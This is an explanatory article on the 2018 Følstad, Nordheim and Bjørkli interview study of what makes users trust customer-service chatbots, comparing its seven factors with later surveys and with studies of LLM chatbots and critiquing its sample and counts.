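# What makes users trust a customer-service chatbot: the 2018 interview study by Følstad, Nordheim and Bjørkli

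## What was the study, and what did it mean by trust?

A customer-service chatbot is a computer program that answers customers' questions in ordinary written language, usually in a chat window on a company's website. Companies use it to handle frequent, simple requests and pass harder ones to human staff. This works only if customers are willing to rely on what the program tells them. Asbjørn Følstad of SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, and Cecilie Bertinussen Nordheim and Cato Alexander Bjørkli of the University of Oslo interviewed thirteen users of such chatbots about what affects that willingness. Their paper, *What Makes Users Trust a Chatbot for Customer Service?*, appeared in the proceedings of the Internet Science conference, held in St Petersburg on 24–26 October 2018.

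Companies were then taking up chatbots quickly. *Chatbots for Customer Service* (Følstad and Skjuve, 2019) describes two waves of interest. The first, in the early 2000s, centred on "virtual agents" that answered frequently asked questions. The second began in about 2016, when Microsoft, Facebook and Google started promoting conversational software, and Norwegian banks, insurers, telecom companies and municipalities joined it early. Customers were less keen. The paper cites a survey of more than 7,000 customer-service users by the consultancy Forrester, in which 60% were satisfied with chat when a human answered and 50% when a virtual agent did. Respondents complained that virtual agents could not handle complex requests and that companies forced customers to use them.

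Researchers had studied trust between people, trust in websites and trust in robots at length, but had done little work on trust in chatbots. In *An Initial Model of Trust in Chatbots for Customer Service* (2019), Nordheim, Følstad and Bjørkli could name only one earlier study of trust in customer-service chatbots, their own. This partly explains why they began with interviews. A questionnaire can only measure factors its designers have already thought of, and in 2018 nobody had a tested list of the factors that affect trust in chatbots.

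### How the chatbots worked

The great majority of customer-service chatbots at the time were intent-based. An intent is something a customer might want, such as seeing an invoice or blocking a phone subscription. Company staff list the intents in advance and write an answer for each.

Conversations with the two Norwegian chatbots that Følstad and Skjuve studied began with a short greeting, some information about the chatbot and an invitation to type a question freely. A machine-learning model then matched the message to one of several thousand intents, and the chatbot returned the answer for that intent, often after asking follow-up questions with a fixed set of options. Kvale, Freddi and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the User Experience of Customer Service Chatbots*, give the example of a message about invoicing, where the chatbot may ask whether the customer wants to see an invoice,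 ask about a particular one or pay one. They studied Telmi, a chatbot with more than 2,700 intents that the telecom company Telenor introduced in Norway in 2019. Telmi could also look up a logged-in customer's data use or order a SIM card, because Telenor had connected it to its business systems. If a chatbot had no answer, or the customer disliked its answer, the usual last resort was to hand the conversation to a member of staff.

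Such a chatbot most often goes wrong at the matching step. It may pick the wrong intent, which developers call a false positive, or miss an intent that is on its list, a false negative. Adding intents lets the chatbot cover more requests but, as Kvale and colleagues point out, also gives it more chances to pick a wrong one. One remedy uses the model's confidence in its prediction. In *Conversational Repair in Chatbots for Customer Service*, Følstad and Taylor (2020) studied a version of this in a live chatbot. When confidence fell below a set threshold, the chatbot expressed uncertainty and offered a few likely alternatives instead of a single answer.

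Chatbots that run on a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned to produce text from a huge amount of existing text, typically skip the matching step. Zylowski, Sautchuk-Patricio and colleagues (2024), in *User Study on the Trustworthiness, Usability and Explainability*, built one chatbot of each kind to advise German school pupils on careers, and the differences they describe also apply to customer service. Their intent-based chatbot chose among answers its developers had written and gave a stock reply when it recognised nothing. Their LLM chatbot generated a reply to whatever the pupil typed and could use details from earlier in the conversation. The developers steered it with written instructions (prompts) but did not approve each answer beforehand.

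*Conversational Breakdown in a Customer Service Chatbot* (Følstad, Law and van As, 2024) names two risks of that flexibility: hallucinations, which are statements without a basis in the model's training data, and answers that depart from company policy. The two kinds of chatbot therefore tend to fail differently. A false positive from an intent-based chatbot is usually a correct answer to some other question, so a customer who asked about a refund and got a text about delivery times can see the mistake. An LLM chatbot may instead give a well-written answer about the refund that states a rule the company does not have. The thirteen interviewees' remarks about being understood or misunderstood concern the older, intent-based kind.

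### What "trust" meant

The team took its definition of trust from organisational research. In *Not so different after all* (1998), Denise Rousseau and her colleagues compared how different disciplines used the word and looked for what they shared. They defined trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability because one has positive expectations of what the other party intends or will do. By this definition, a customer trusts a chatbot only if they have something at stake and expect a good answer. The stakes may be ten wasted minutes, or a late payment because the chatbot gave the wrong due date.

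The study drew on three earlier models for ideas about where such willingness comes from. The oldest, set out by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), concerns people at work. It traces trust to three qualities that one person sees in another: ability, meaning competence in the matter at hand (Følstad, Nordheim and Bjørkli also speak of expertise); benevolence, meaning goodwill towards the person who trusts; and integrity, meaning keeping to principles which that person accepts. People also differ in how readily they trust others in general. Mayer and colleagues distinguished trusting someone from acting on that trust. Whether a trusting person takes a risk depends on how large the risk looks.

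Cynthia Corritore and two co-authors published the second model, for websites, in 2003. They held that trust in a site depends on its credibility, its ease of use and how likely the user thinks a bad outcome is. They divided credibility into honesty, expertise, predictability and reputation. The third model comes from research on robots. In 2011, Peter Hancock and colleagues grouped the influences on trust by whether they belong to the human, the robot or the environment. Their scheme classifies these influences more than it explains how they work, but researchers can use it to look for influences outside the robot.

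The models differ somewhat on risk. For Corritore and her co-authors, perceived risk helps determine trust. For Mayer and colleagues, it matters later, when a person decides whether to act on the trust they have. Suppose a customer says, "I would ask the chatbot about opening hours but not about my mortgage." They may trust the chatbot less on mortgages, or they may trust it equally on both but need more trust before they will ask about a mortgage. An interviewer can easily miss the difference, since most people would say in either case that they don't trust the chatbot with a mortgage.

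Some scholars would object to using the word "trust" for a chatbot at all. Friedman, Kahn and Howe (2000) wrote in *Trust Online* that "People trust people, not technology." They argued that trust holds between parties who can feel goodwill, extend it to others and experience betrayal, which takes consciousness and agency that no technical system had. They knew that people say they trust their brakes, but thought this loose usage did harm. If a server fails and a user loses data, for example, treating the technical fault as a breach of trust leads people to look for a moral remedy when an engineering one would do. They also considered the objection that something as complex as the Internet creates an atmosphere of trust and so takes part in the relationship. They replied that people only use their surroundings to judge how vulnerable they are and how much goodwill other people have.

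The argument is a strong one against speaking of a chatbot's benevolence or integrity, but it has little force against speaking of its ability. Later researchers on trust in technology have mostly avoided the problem. According to Følstad, Law and van As, these researchers treat trust as a willingness to depend on the technology, and replace the three human qualities with ones a machine can plainly have, such as functionality and reliability. A customer-service chatbot also has a company behind it. Friedman and colleagues wrote of customers judging the goodwill of the organisation they deal with, so even on their strict view the customer has somebody to trust. The 2018 study kept the word "trust" for the chatbot and also asked about its surroundings, which seems reasonable.

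Whether users trust a chatbot is a separate question from whether their trust is warranted, meaning that it matches how reliable the chatbot is. Friedman and colleagues stressed that trusting too much and trusting too little are both harmful mistakes. A customer who believes a wrong answer about a notice period may pay for an extra month, while one who ignores a right answer waits in a telephone queue needlessly. Følstad, Law and van As cite a 2023 review of research on automated systems, which found that users' trust falls more steeply when a system gets worse than it rises when the system improves by a comparable amount.

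Trust can also respond to things that have no bearing on reliability. Friedman and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, an organisation whose seal of approval on websites looked like an independent check on privacy. TRUSTe gave the seal to any organisation that followed its own posted privacy policy, even if that policy did not protect privacy at all. Becker and Ontrup (2025) suspected something similar of LLM chatbots when they surveyed 526 students and employees of a German university that had put its own interface on a commercial model. They assumed that visible changes, such as a new interface, affect how people perceive the system and therefore whether they use it safely. The interviews can reveal what raises or lowers a customer's trust, but finding out whether that trust was justified would take a separate check of the chatbot's answers.

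### How the team ran the interviews

The team recruited people who were already using a chatbot. Four Norwegian service providers let their chatbots display an invitation at the end of a conversation, and customers who accepted went on to a questionnaire, where they could volunteer for an interview. Participants could therefore talk about a recent time they had used a chatbot for their own needs. This was an advantage over much of the earlier research on conversational software, which, as Følstad and Skjuve note, took place in laboratories.

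This recruitment procedure probably also favoured people who were patient or whose conversation had gone tolerably well, because anyone who closed the window in irritation halfway through would not have reached the invitation. Twenty-eight people volunteered. Fourteen replied when the researchers contacted them, and the team excluded one who turned out to be working on a chatbot project. Each participant received a gift card worth 250 Norwegian kroner, roughly 25 euros at the time.

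Thirteen interviews is a small number, but not unreasonably small for this kind of study. Interviewers often stop when new conversations no longer bring up new ideas, a point they call saturation. Følstad and Skjuve checked for this in their own interviews with 24 chatbot users. The first quarter of the interviews produced more than 60% of the ideas they recorded, and the last quarter less than 15%. These figures suggest that a dozen or so interviews can bring out most of the common themes, but they give no basis for estimating what share of customers would agree with any one theme.

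The interviews were in Norwegian and semi-structured, meaning that the interviewer had a prepared list of topics but let participants answer at length and asked follow-up questions. The most important detail of the design is that participants first said in their own words what made them trust the chatbot or hold back, and only then did the interviewer raise particular subjects. These were risk, expertise, ease of use, reputation and human-likeness, which covers features such as a name, a picture or a personal tone that make the chatbot seem more like a person.

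The first four of those prompts match items in Corritore's model of trust in websites. Human-likeness comes instead from the fact that chatbots, unlike web pages, converse. There was already some evidence that this could matter. Nordheim and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Ewart de Visser and others, which found that trust in a more humanlike agent held up better when the agent's performance broke down.

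Participants reflected freely before the interviewer gave any prompts, so a factor that someone raised unasked is fairly good evidence that it was on their mind. An answer to a prompt is weaker evidence, because the participant may just be being polite, and most people can find something to say about reputation or risk once an interviewer has mentioned it. Two of the factors the team reported, human-likeness and risk, were also on the list of prompts, so for those two it matters a good deal whether a remark came before or after the prompts.

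The researchers analysed the interviews using thematic analysis, a standard method for such material. The analyst gives each relevant passage a short label, or code. A remark such as "it answered something I hadn't asked" might get the code "misunderstood request". The analyst then compares the codes, groups related ones into broader themes and checks that the themes fit the passages. Each step involves judgement, so another team could draw the boundaries between themes somewhat differently. Følstad, Nordheim and Bjørkli identified seven factors, four relating to the chatbot and three to the service around it.

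## What did the thirteen users say affects their trust?

Nine of the thirteen participants said their trust depended on whether the chatbot understood a request and gave useful help, a factor Følstad and colleagues called "interpretation and advice". No other factor came up in as many interviews. In the table below, "service context" means the company behind the chatbot and the matter the customer brings to it. The numbers add up to more than thirteen because a participant could mention several factors.

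| Factor | Group | Participants | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretation and advice | Chatbot | 9 | Whether the chatbot understands the request and answers it well |
| Human-likeness | Chatbot | 6 | Whether it resembles a human conversation partner |
| Self-presentation | Chatbot | 3 | How it introduces itself and describes what it can do |
| Professional appearance | Chatbot | 2 | Whether it comes across as a competent piece of work |
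| Brand | Service context | 5 | The user's existing view of the company |
| Security and privacy | Service context | 5 | Whether information is safe in the chat |
| Risk | Service context | 2 | What could go wrong, given the topic of the request |

### Factors in the chatbot

The factor "interpretation and advice" covers two things that can fail separately. A chatbot may mistake a question about moving a due date for one about paying an invoice, or it may understand the request but give an answer too general to help. A developer would want to distinguish these failures, because the first calls for retraining the model and the second for rewriting the answer. Customers often can't tell which has happened, so a single factor fairly describes their experience.

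Interpretation has no close equivalent on web pages, since a page does not have to work out what its reader wants. Nordheim and colleagues later gave interpretation and brand as examples of what the interviews had added to general research on trust in interactive systems.

Six participants said human-likeness affected trust, while three argued against it. Two of the three thought a human-like chatbot would be nicer to use but no easier to trust, and the other thought that too human a chatbot could reduce trust. The distinction between liking and trusting is sensible, since a customer can enjoy a friendly greeting and still check the due date on the invoice. In the interviews by Følstad and Skjuve, 13 of 24 users found their chatbot human-like and seven said this improved the experience, which is a weaker claim than saying it made them trust the chatbot. One user in that study worried that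 a human-like picture could make people think the chatbot was more capable than it was, which would be a good reason to trust a very human chatbot less.

Fewer participants mentioned self-presentation and professional appearance, which can be hard to separate from human-likeness. For example, a chatbot might open with "Hi, I'm Kari, a digital assistant. I can help with simple questions about your invoice." The name is human-like, the description of what Kari can do is self-presentation, and the tidy wording looks professional. A participant who said only that this greeting inspired confidence could mean any of the three.

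### Factors in the service context

Brand can affect trust before the chatbot has answered anything. A new user hasn't seen how the chatbot answers but may have been a customer of the bank for twenty years. One respondent to the team's 2019 questionnaire wrote, "I'm trusting the service provider I contact", and expected the chatbot to live up to that trust.

Security and privacy concern what happens to the information a customer types in, whereas risk concerns the topic of the request. A customer may think the chat is completely secure and still not want to ask the chatbot about a mortgage, because a wrong answer would be expensive.

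In practice, security and privacy overlap with risk, and the team later divided them differently. When Nordheim and colleagues sorted the free-text answers to the 2019 questionnaire, they put remarks about not having to give personal information under risk. If the 2018 analysis had merged the two factors, the combined factor would have had between five and seven participants, depending on how many people mentioned both. With seven, it would have come second in the table. Risk's low count of two is therefore partly a result of how the researchers separated the factors.

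### The benefits and problems users named

The interviews also covered what participants liked and disliked about the chatbots more generally. All thirteen praised fast, accessible help, the only point they all agreed on. It is not among the seven factors because the researchers coded speed as a benefit of using a chatbot, not as a reason to trust one.

The two are arguably worth keeping apart, because a customer may try a chatbot without expecting much from it. Some of the users Følstad and Skjuve interviewed knew that their request was probably too complex, but typed it in anyway because it took so little effort. If trust is a willingness to be vulnerable, these people hardly needed any, since they risked only half a minute and could still contact a person afterwards.

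A quick reply may make a service seem dependable. When the 2019 questionnaire asked people what made them trust the chatbot, 18.5% of those who gave a meaningful answer mentioned quick responses. The table from the 2018 interviews does not include speed, but this does not show that speed had no effect on trust.

The main problem was misinterpretation, which nine of the thirteen participants named. Nine participants, not necessarily the same ones, also linked interpretation and advice to trust. Together, these counts are good evidence that being understood mattered to this group.

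Six participants said that dealing with a machine made it easier to ask simple questions. Presumably people feel less embarrassed about not knowing what a due date is, and worry less about wasting an employee's time, when no employee is there. Making the chatbot seem more human could reduce this benefit, but the interviews do not show whether it would.

### From the findings to design advice

The findings lead to five pieces of advice for companies, some better supported than others: provide efficient and useful help, be open about what the chatbot can and cannot do, give it a human-like tone, build on customers' trust in the brand, and show that security and privacy are a priority.

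Useful help has the most support in the interviews, with nine participants linking it to trust and nine complaining of its absence. A chatbot should obviously answer correctly, but the finding is more informative about priorities, since a company with a limited budget has to choose between, say, improving its list of intents and designing a character. Følstad and Skjuve also concluded that human-likeness was "dwarfed in importance" by the ability to handle requests.

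The advice on tone is the most doubtful of the five if the aim is trust. Six participants supported it, but three disagreed, and two of those three would have accepted a human-like tone to make the chatbot pleasant. A company could reasonably follow the advice just to make its chatbot more pleasant.

The advice on brand and the advice on security and privacy each draw on five participants. One of Følstad and Skjuve's users feared that a hacker might get a social security number typed into the chat. A reassuring notice might calm this user whether or not the system was safe, and most customers have no way to check.

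Brand and tone present the same difficulty. A company could put its logo on the chat window, give the chatbot a warm manner and gain trust without improving the answers. Some of that trust might be warranted, because a company that has been careful with its customers' money for years may well have tested its chatbot carefully too. But being good at banking doesn't guarantee being good at matching messages to intents, and a warm manner is even weaker evidence than reputation, because a bad chatbot can have one as easily as a good one. Two of Følstad and Skjuve's 24 users had not realised before the interview that they had been writing to a machine. People in that position may be judging the answers by the standards they would apply to a trained employee.

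Only three participants mentioned how the chatbot presents itself, so the advice to be open about its limitations has the least support of the five by participant count. Yet it seems the most likely to produce warranted trust, because a chatbot that says it can handle only simple questions gives customers a reason to rely on it for opening hours and to call about a mortgage. Some evidence suggests that such statements work. Nineteen of Følstad and Skjuve's 24 users thought their chatbot could handle simple requests and did not expect it to match a human adviser, which was about right. Følstad and Skjuve were surprised, and suggested that the chatbots' own opening statements might explain it. Their other explanation was that users can often see at once whether an answer is any good.

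However, customers cannot tell from a general statement at the start whether a particular answer is wrong. Følstad and Taylor studied a method that comes closer to what customers need, in which the chatbot expresses uncertainty when the model's confidence is low. A company could better justify using its brand or a friendly tone if its chatbot did something similar.

### How much the counts can tell us

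The numbers are too small to treat the table's order, from interpretation down to risk, as a ranking. Only one more user mentioned human-likeness than brand. Even if the thirteen had been a random sample of chatbot users, the 95% confidence interval for nine out of thirteen would run from about 42% to 87%, and the interval for five out of thirteen from about 18% to 64%.

The thirteen were volunteers who already used chatbots, not a random sample. People who refuse to use chatbots might give different reasons for trusting or distrusting them, perhaps with privacy much higher on the list. The interviews are therefore better evidence about what affects trust among users than about what would persuade people who avoid chatbots.

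The counts also do not separate spontaneous remarks from prompted ones, which affects more factors than human-likeness and risk. A question about expertise could easily prompt a remark about good answers, and a question about reputation could prompt one about the company's brand.

The interviewer also asked about ease of use, but it is not among the seven factors, so prompting users about a topic did not automatically make it a factor. One likely reason is that almost everyone finds it easy to type into a chat window, so users seldom mention ease of use as a reason for trusting one chatbot more than another. In the 2019 questionnaire, it averaged 6.3 on a scale from 1 to 7. Another possibility, which fits a remark by Nordheim and colleagues, is that complaints about being misunderstood are partly complaints about ease of use.

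The 2018 paper includes no measure of agreement between independent coders for the interviews. For the team's 2019 questionnaire, two analysts coded the free-text answers separately, and Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was above 0.70 for every category.

Interview studies usually don't report such a figure. McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte (2019), in *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research*, examined papers from two leading conferences on how people use computers. Of the 179 that used interviews and described their analysis, only 16 (8.9%) reported a statistical measure of agreement. McDonald and her co-authors think such measures are pointless or even harmful for some kinds of research, such as when coding is only a step towards developing ideas. But they see "a strong argument" for one when the findings depend on how often something occurs.

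Some researchers would reject this criticism entirely. Crabtree (2025), in *H is for human and how (not) to evaluate qualitative research*, argues that sample sizes, code counts and agreement scores are the wrong way to judge work that aims to understand people's experience. He wrote the article after a journal rejected one of his interview studies, which a reviewer had criticized for having only five interviewees. He proposes other criteria, including whether a study supplies concepts that alert other researchers to what to look for.

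Judged that way, the 2018 study does well. One person who trusts a chatbot because of the bank behind it is enough to show that brand can matter, and a second coder would add little. But Crabtree's argument doesn't support the claim that brand matters more than risk. That claim is quantitative, so it needs the sort of evidence he thinks reviewers demand too often.

Counting is still worth doing in a study like this. *Real qualitative researchers do not count*, an article on using numbers in qualitative research, defends counting as a way to document and test interpretations, but warns against counts that mislead or lack context. Følstad and Skjuve took roughly this approach in their own interviews, reporting how many users raised each topic but stating that the numbers were "not intended as a quantification". Someone must first decide what counts as one instance of a thing, a difficulty Onwuegbuzie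 (2025) discusses in *On quantitizing revisited*. Here, for example, it is unclear where privacy ends and risk begins.

Nine of the thirteen participants in the 2018 study named misinterpretation as a problem, but only two of the 24 in Følstad and Skjuve's interview study reported trouble being understood. Both studies recruited users of Norwegian customer-service chatbots through an invitation in the chat. The chatbots may have differed in quality, or the questions may have drawn out different complaints. Either way, neither figure is a reliable estimate of how often users in general feel misunderstood.

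The last problem is that the reasons people give for trusting something are not always what caused them to trust it, and a larger sample would not fix this. Følstad and Skjuve conceded that a chatbot's appearance might affect users in ways they do not recall or acknowledge. A customer who has just received a good answer may also look back on the chatbot as professional, secure and pleasantly human, and then give these qualities as reasons for trust, even though the trust came entirely from the answer.

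Følstad and colleagues described the study as exploratory, and in 2019 the same three researchers called it "small-scale" and its results "indications". They defended it by saying they had set out to find candidate factors that others could then measure. This answers most of the objections to the sample and the coding, because a factor needs only a plausible case to count as a candidate. It is a weaker defence of the design advice, since a company that follows the advice is already treating the candidates as causes.

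## Do larger surveys and later interviews give the same answers?

The three researchers soon began to measure factors that might affect trust themselves. For their 2019 questionnaire, Nordheim and colleagues recruited customers who had just finished a conversation with one of four Norwegian chatbots. They received 175 responses and excluded 21, mostly because people had not finished the questionnaire or had overlooked the reversed wording of some statements. The remaining 154 people were 41 years old on average, and 57% of them had used a chatbot only one to three times before.

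Respondents rated statements about seven factors that the team took from earlier research on trust in people, websites and other technology. Only two of these, human-likeness and risk, share a name with one of the seven factors from the interviews. The team also asked respondents to explain in their own words what made them trust the chatbot, to catch anything the earlier research had missed.

### Which ratings went with trust

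Respondents rated up to five statements about each factor, such as "The chatbot appears knowledgeable" for perceived expertise, from 1 (disagree completely) to 7 (agree completely). They rated five statements about trust on the same scale. The researchers then used multiple regression to estimate how closely each factor was associated with trust among people who gave the same ratings on the other six.

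| Factor | Mean rating (1–7) | Coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived expertise | 5.32 | .31 | below .01 |
| Propensity to trust technology | 5.12 | .18 | below .01 |
| Human-likeness | 4.78 | .17 | .05 |
| Risk | 2.12 | −.17 | below .05 |
| Ease of use | 6.29 | .13 | .08 |
| Predictability | 5.54 | .12 | .09 |
| Reputation | 4.25 | .01 | .85 |

Propensity to trust technology is a person's general readiness to trust technical systems. Predictability means that the chatbot behaved as the user expected, and reputation is what other people think of it.

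The coefficients are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely ratings spread around their average. If two users give the same ratings on everything except the chatbot's expertise, and one rates its expertise a standard deviation (1.72 points) higher, the regression predicts that this user's trust will be .31 standard deviations higher, or roughly 0.4 points on the seven-point scale. The minus sign for risk means that people who saw more risk trusted the chatbot less. The p-value is the probability of getting a coefficient at least this far from zero if the factor had no connection with trust. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below .05. Together, the seven factors accounted for about 60% of the variation in trust (adjusted R² = .60).

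Ease of use has a small coefficient partly because nearly everyone rated it highly, so it can't explain why some people trusted the chatbot more than others did. A chatbot that was very hard to use might well lose people's trust, but few people in this sample had used one. The team had also removed two statements from the scale because they didn't fit statistically with the rest. One was that it was easy to make the chatbot do what the user wanted, and users whom the chatbot kept misunderstanding would have disagreed with it.

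Predictability ratings correlated with expertise ratings (.61), so predictability added little to the regression once expertise was included.

The regression may somewhat overstate the link between expertise and trust. In a statistical check of which statements belonged together, two of the five trust statements, including "I trust this chatbot", were more closely related to the expertise statements than to the other trust statements. Some respondents may have seen little difference between trusting the chatbot and feeling confident about its competence. To the extent that they didn't distinguish the two, the link only reflects people giving similar answers to similar questions.

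### What people wrote in their own words

Expertise also ranks first in the free-text answers, which don't have this problem. Of the 146 people who gave a meaningful answer, 28.1% mentioned correct answers, 16.4% concrete answers, 9.6% well-phrased answers and 9.6% the chatbot's understanding of the question. The researchers counted all four as aspects of expertise. Quick responses came up in 18.5% of answers, the company's brand in 17.1%, and human-likeness and risk in 6.2% each.

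The question was "What makes you experience trust in this chatbot?", which assumes that the person trusts it. Eleven people rejected this assumption. One wrote that "Trust is a concept I will not use on not-living things", a view similar to what Friedman, Kahn and Howe had argued. The same person still thought a chatbot was suitable for an easy task such as finding a bank account number.

### How the team arrived at five factors

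Nordheim and colleagues combined the ratings and free-text answers in a model with five factors: perceived expertise, responsiveness, brand, risk and propensity to trust technology. Both the ratings and the free text supported expertise and risk. Support for propensity to trust technology came mainly from the ratings, although the researchers also took the answers from people who rejected trust in chatbots as a sign of individual differences. Responsiveness and brand came only from the free text, because the questionnaire had no rating scale for either. The team said researchers would need to develop such scales before testing these two factors.

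The seven rated factors explain 60% of the variation in trust. Four of them are not in the five-factor model, so the figure does not show how much that model explains.

Leaving out human-likeness was a close decision. Its coefficient was as large as the one for risk, and nine people mentioned each in the free text, but its estimate was less precise. Judging by the published test statistics, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to .34 for human-likeness and from about −.30 to −.04 for risk. We can therefore be less sure that human-likeness matters at all, but we have no reason from this to think it matters less than risk.

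The table compares the 2018 list with the 2019 model to show what changed. The team did not publish such a comparison, so the table is based on how they sorted the free-text answers.

| 2018 interviews | 2019 model | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation and advice | Perceived expertise | Renamed and widened |
| Self-presentation | Perceived expertise | Absorbed |
| Professional appearance | Perceived expertise | Absorbed |
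| Human-likeness | None | Dropped |
| Brand | Brand | Kept |
| Security and privacy | Risk | Absorbed |
| Risk | Risk | Kept and widened |
| None | Responsiveness | Added |
| None | Propensity to trust technology | Added |

Grouping answers into broad categories loses some distinctions. One respondent liked that the chatbot was honest about what it could and could not do, and the researchers classed this as expertise, although admitting limits is quite different from seeming competent.

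Privacy may also deserve to be treated as a separate factor. A 2026 review of research on retail chatbots, *Unravelling the dynamics of privacy, security, and trust in AI-powered self-service chatbots*, starts its explanation of trust with privacy. According to the review, customers who are unsure what happens to their data see the chatbot as less secure, and therefore trust both the chatbot and the retailer less.

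Responsiveness is an odd addition, since a year earlier the same team had treated speed as a benefit of chatbots and not as a reason to trust them. Some of the answers it is based on are also about more than speed. One person wrote, "It did right away understand what I wanted and could quickly help me", which praises the chatbot's understanding at least as much as its speed. A few respondents even thought a short delay might help, because an instant reply shows that the chatbot is a machine.

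The questionnaire is not an independent replication of the interviews. According to the 2018 paper, the thirteen interviewees volunteered through a questionnaire that would be reported in a later publication. The 2019 study fits this description, so the thirteen are probably among its 154 respondents. Counting them twice would do little harm because they would make up only 8% of the sample. It matters more that both studies probably concerned the same four chatbots, and that the people sorting the free-text answers knew the list from the interviews. They drew their categories from the answers instead of applying that list, but they must have found it hard to forget.

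### When the chatbot could not help

Følstad and Skjuve interviewed 24 users in 2019 about their experience with two chatbots and their reasons for using them, not about trust in particular. One chatbot had a woman's name and picture, and the other presented itself as a robot. Eighteen users seemed indifferent to the pictures. Seven said it made no difference whether a human or a machine served them, as long as they got help.

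Eight of the 24 did not get the help they wanted from the chatbot. Two had not understood its advice, and six had asked for something it could not do. Five of the eight followed the chatbot's suggestion to contact customer service, where staff solved the problem. These users were not necessarily dissatisfied. One had asked the same question twice without success before the chatbot referred them to staff, and reported that "everything worked out".

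In the questionnaire, by contrast, only seven people (4.8%) gave the chance to reach a human as a reason for trust, and the team left this factor out of the model. The difference may come from whom the researchers asked and when. Most of the 154 respondents rated their chatbot's expertise highly, and people who have just had a question answered have little reason to think about what would have happened if the chatbot had failed.

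Users can also tolerate a failure without trusting the chatbot. An easy route to a human makes a failure less serious, so it may work mainly by lowering the risk.

### Surveys by other researchers

*Privacy Concerns in Chatbot Interactions* (Belen Saglam, Nurse and Hodges, 2021) built on the 2018 interviews but surveyed a very different group. Its 491 respondents matched the British population in age, gender and ethnicity, and did not have to be users of any particular chatbot. They rated how important five features were in deciding whether to trust a chatbot. The quality of its responses came first and correct grammar second, ahead of friendliness, a picture and the chatbot's gender. People under 45 cared more about friendliness and pictures than older people did, which might partly explain why studies disagree about human-likeness.

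The result for grammar suggests that the 2018 counts may understate how much some factors matter to users. Følstad and his co-authors had treated correct grammar as part of professional appearance, which only two of the thirteen interviewees brought up. Mistakes are presumably rare when company staff write the answers in advance, and people seldom give the absence of rare mistakes as a reason for trust, though they may still care about grammar when asked.

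The British respondents also worried about privacy, above all about how to delete information they had given to a chatbot. Those over 45 worried more. But Belen Saglam and her co-authors asked about privacy and trust in separate questions, so their survey can't show whether people would value privacy more than good answers.

Risk carried more weight in a survey of bank customers in India. Alagarsamy and Mehrolia (2023), in *Exploring chatbot trust*, analysed answers from 435 users of four banks' chatbots, recruited largely through social media and personal contacts. They tested twelve factors, which together accounted for 38.6% of the variation in trust. Perceived risk had the largest significant coefficient (−.174), ahead of service quality and usefulness (both .143) and a general disposition to trust (.136).

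This appears to contradict the Norwegian result. Customers may well see more risk in asking about their savings than about a phone subscription, but the design of the survey probably contributed too. Alagarsamy and Mehrolia split what the Norwegian team called expertise into several scales, including service quality, information quality and usefulness. These scales overlap heavily, and overlapping factors in a regression each tend to get a smaller coefficient than one combined factor would. On its own, service quality correlated more strongly with trust (.45) than risk did (−.38).

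The two surveys found almost identical coefficients for ease of use, .129 in Alagarsamy and Mehrolia's and .13 in Nordheim and colleagues', but only the first was statistically significant. Alagarsamy and Mehrolia's Indian sample was nearly three times as large, and a larger sample can establish a small effect that a smaller one leaves in doubt. Their survey also found that privacy and security concerns had an effect (−.089) separate from that of risk, which gives some support to the decision in the 2018 study to treat the two separately.

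### Chatbots built on large language models

All the Norwegian evidence concerns chatbots whose answers people wrote in advance. In *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, Bouyzourn and Birch (2025) studied nearly the same factors for a chatbot that generates its own answers, but replaced one factor, propensity to trust technology, with transparency. They surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh, 77 of whom studied computer science.

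Perceived expertise was again the strongest factor, with a coefficient of .34. The only other significant factor was risk (.19). Transparency (.15), ease of use (.12), predictability (.03), human-likeness (−.01) and reputation (−.01) were not significant. Together, the seven factors accounted for 43.9% of the variation in trust. The coefficients seem to be in points on the five-point scale, not in standard deviations, so we can't conclude from them that expertise matters slightly more for ChatGPT than for the Norwegian chatbots.

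The sign for risk is positive because Bouyzourn and Birch measured risk as ethical compliance, so a high score means that ChatGPT seems safe and ethical. In the Norwegian questionnaire, a high score meant that the user felt vulnerable or unsafe. Both surveys suggest that people trust a chatbot more when they expect less harm from it, though the harms differ. A student might worry about bias or plagiarism, and a customer about a hacked account.

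The four interviews that accompanied the survey provided no stronger evidence that human-likeness builds trust. One student said of ChatGPT, "Any attempt that it makes to be human-like makes me distrust it", and felt that it was trying to trick her.

Other results from Edinburgh raise doubts about whether the students' trust was warranted. Those who said they understood how language models work trusted ChatGPT less than the others did (3.06 against 3.35 out of 5). Students rated its ability to supply references lowest of all the tasks, at 2.19, and rightly, since ChatGPT was known to invent them. Yet those who trusted its references also tended to trust ChatGPT most overall. Perceived expertise can thus be the best predictor of trust but a poor guide to actual expertise, particularly when a chatbot writes well and users can't easily check its answers. One computer science student trusted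 ChatGPT with debugging because he would see that the bug was still there if the answer was wrong, whereas a customer given the wrong cancellation fee wouldn't find out until the bill arrived.

Surveys of LLM chatbots built for customer service, which ChatGPT is not, are only beginning to appear. Lyzen, Waheed and Ul-Ain (2026), in *Trust Formation and Information Disclosure in Generative AI Chatbots for Customer Service*, surveyed employees of a French telecom company. Competence, benevolence, integrity and a general readiness to trust all predicted whether people intended to trust the chatbot, and those who did were more willing to give it personal information. The first three are the qualities that Mayer, Davis and Schoorman had described in colleagues at work. People can evidently answer questions about a program's goodwill even if it has none, though they may be thinking of the company's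 goodwill.

A later survey also provides some evidence that responsiveness is linked to trust. Zhuo, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *When Trust and Privacy Pull in Opposite Directions*, had 588 Chinese consumers complete a shopping task with an AI assistant and then rate it. Those who found it more responsive trusted it more, as did those who thought its information was better. But Zhuo and her co-authors count a reply as responsive only if it is prompt, appropriate and coherent, so their result does little to show that speed by itself creates trust.

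The evidence that trust depends partly on the user is more consistent. In *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models*, De Duro and Veltri (2025) developed a trust scale and tested it on 1,000 people in the United States. People who were more extraverted or more open to experience trusted LLMs more, and more neurotic people trusted them less. People who had never used an LLM also trusted them less than users did, so surveys that recruit only users, like the one in Norway, probably overestimate how much the public trusts chatbots.

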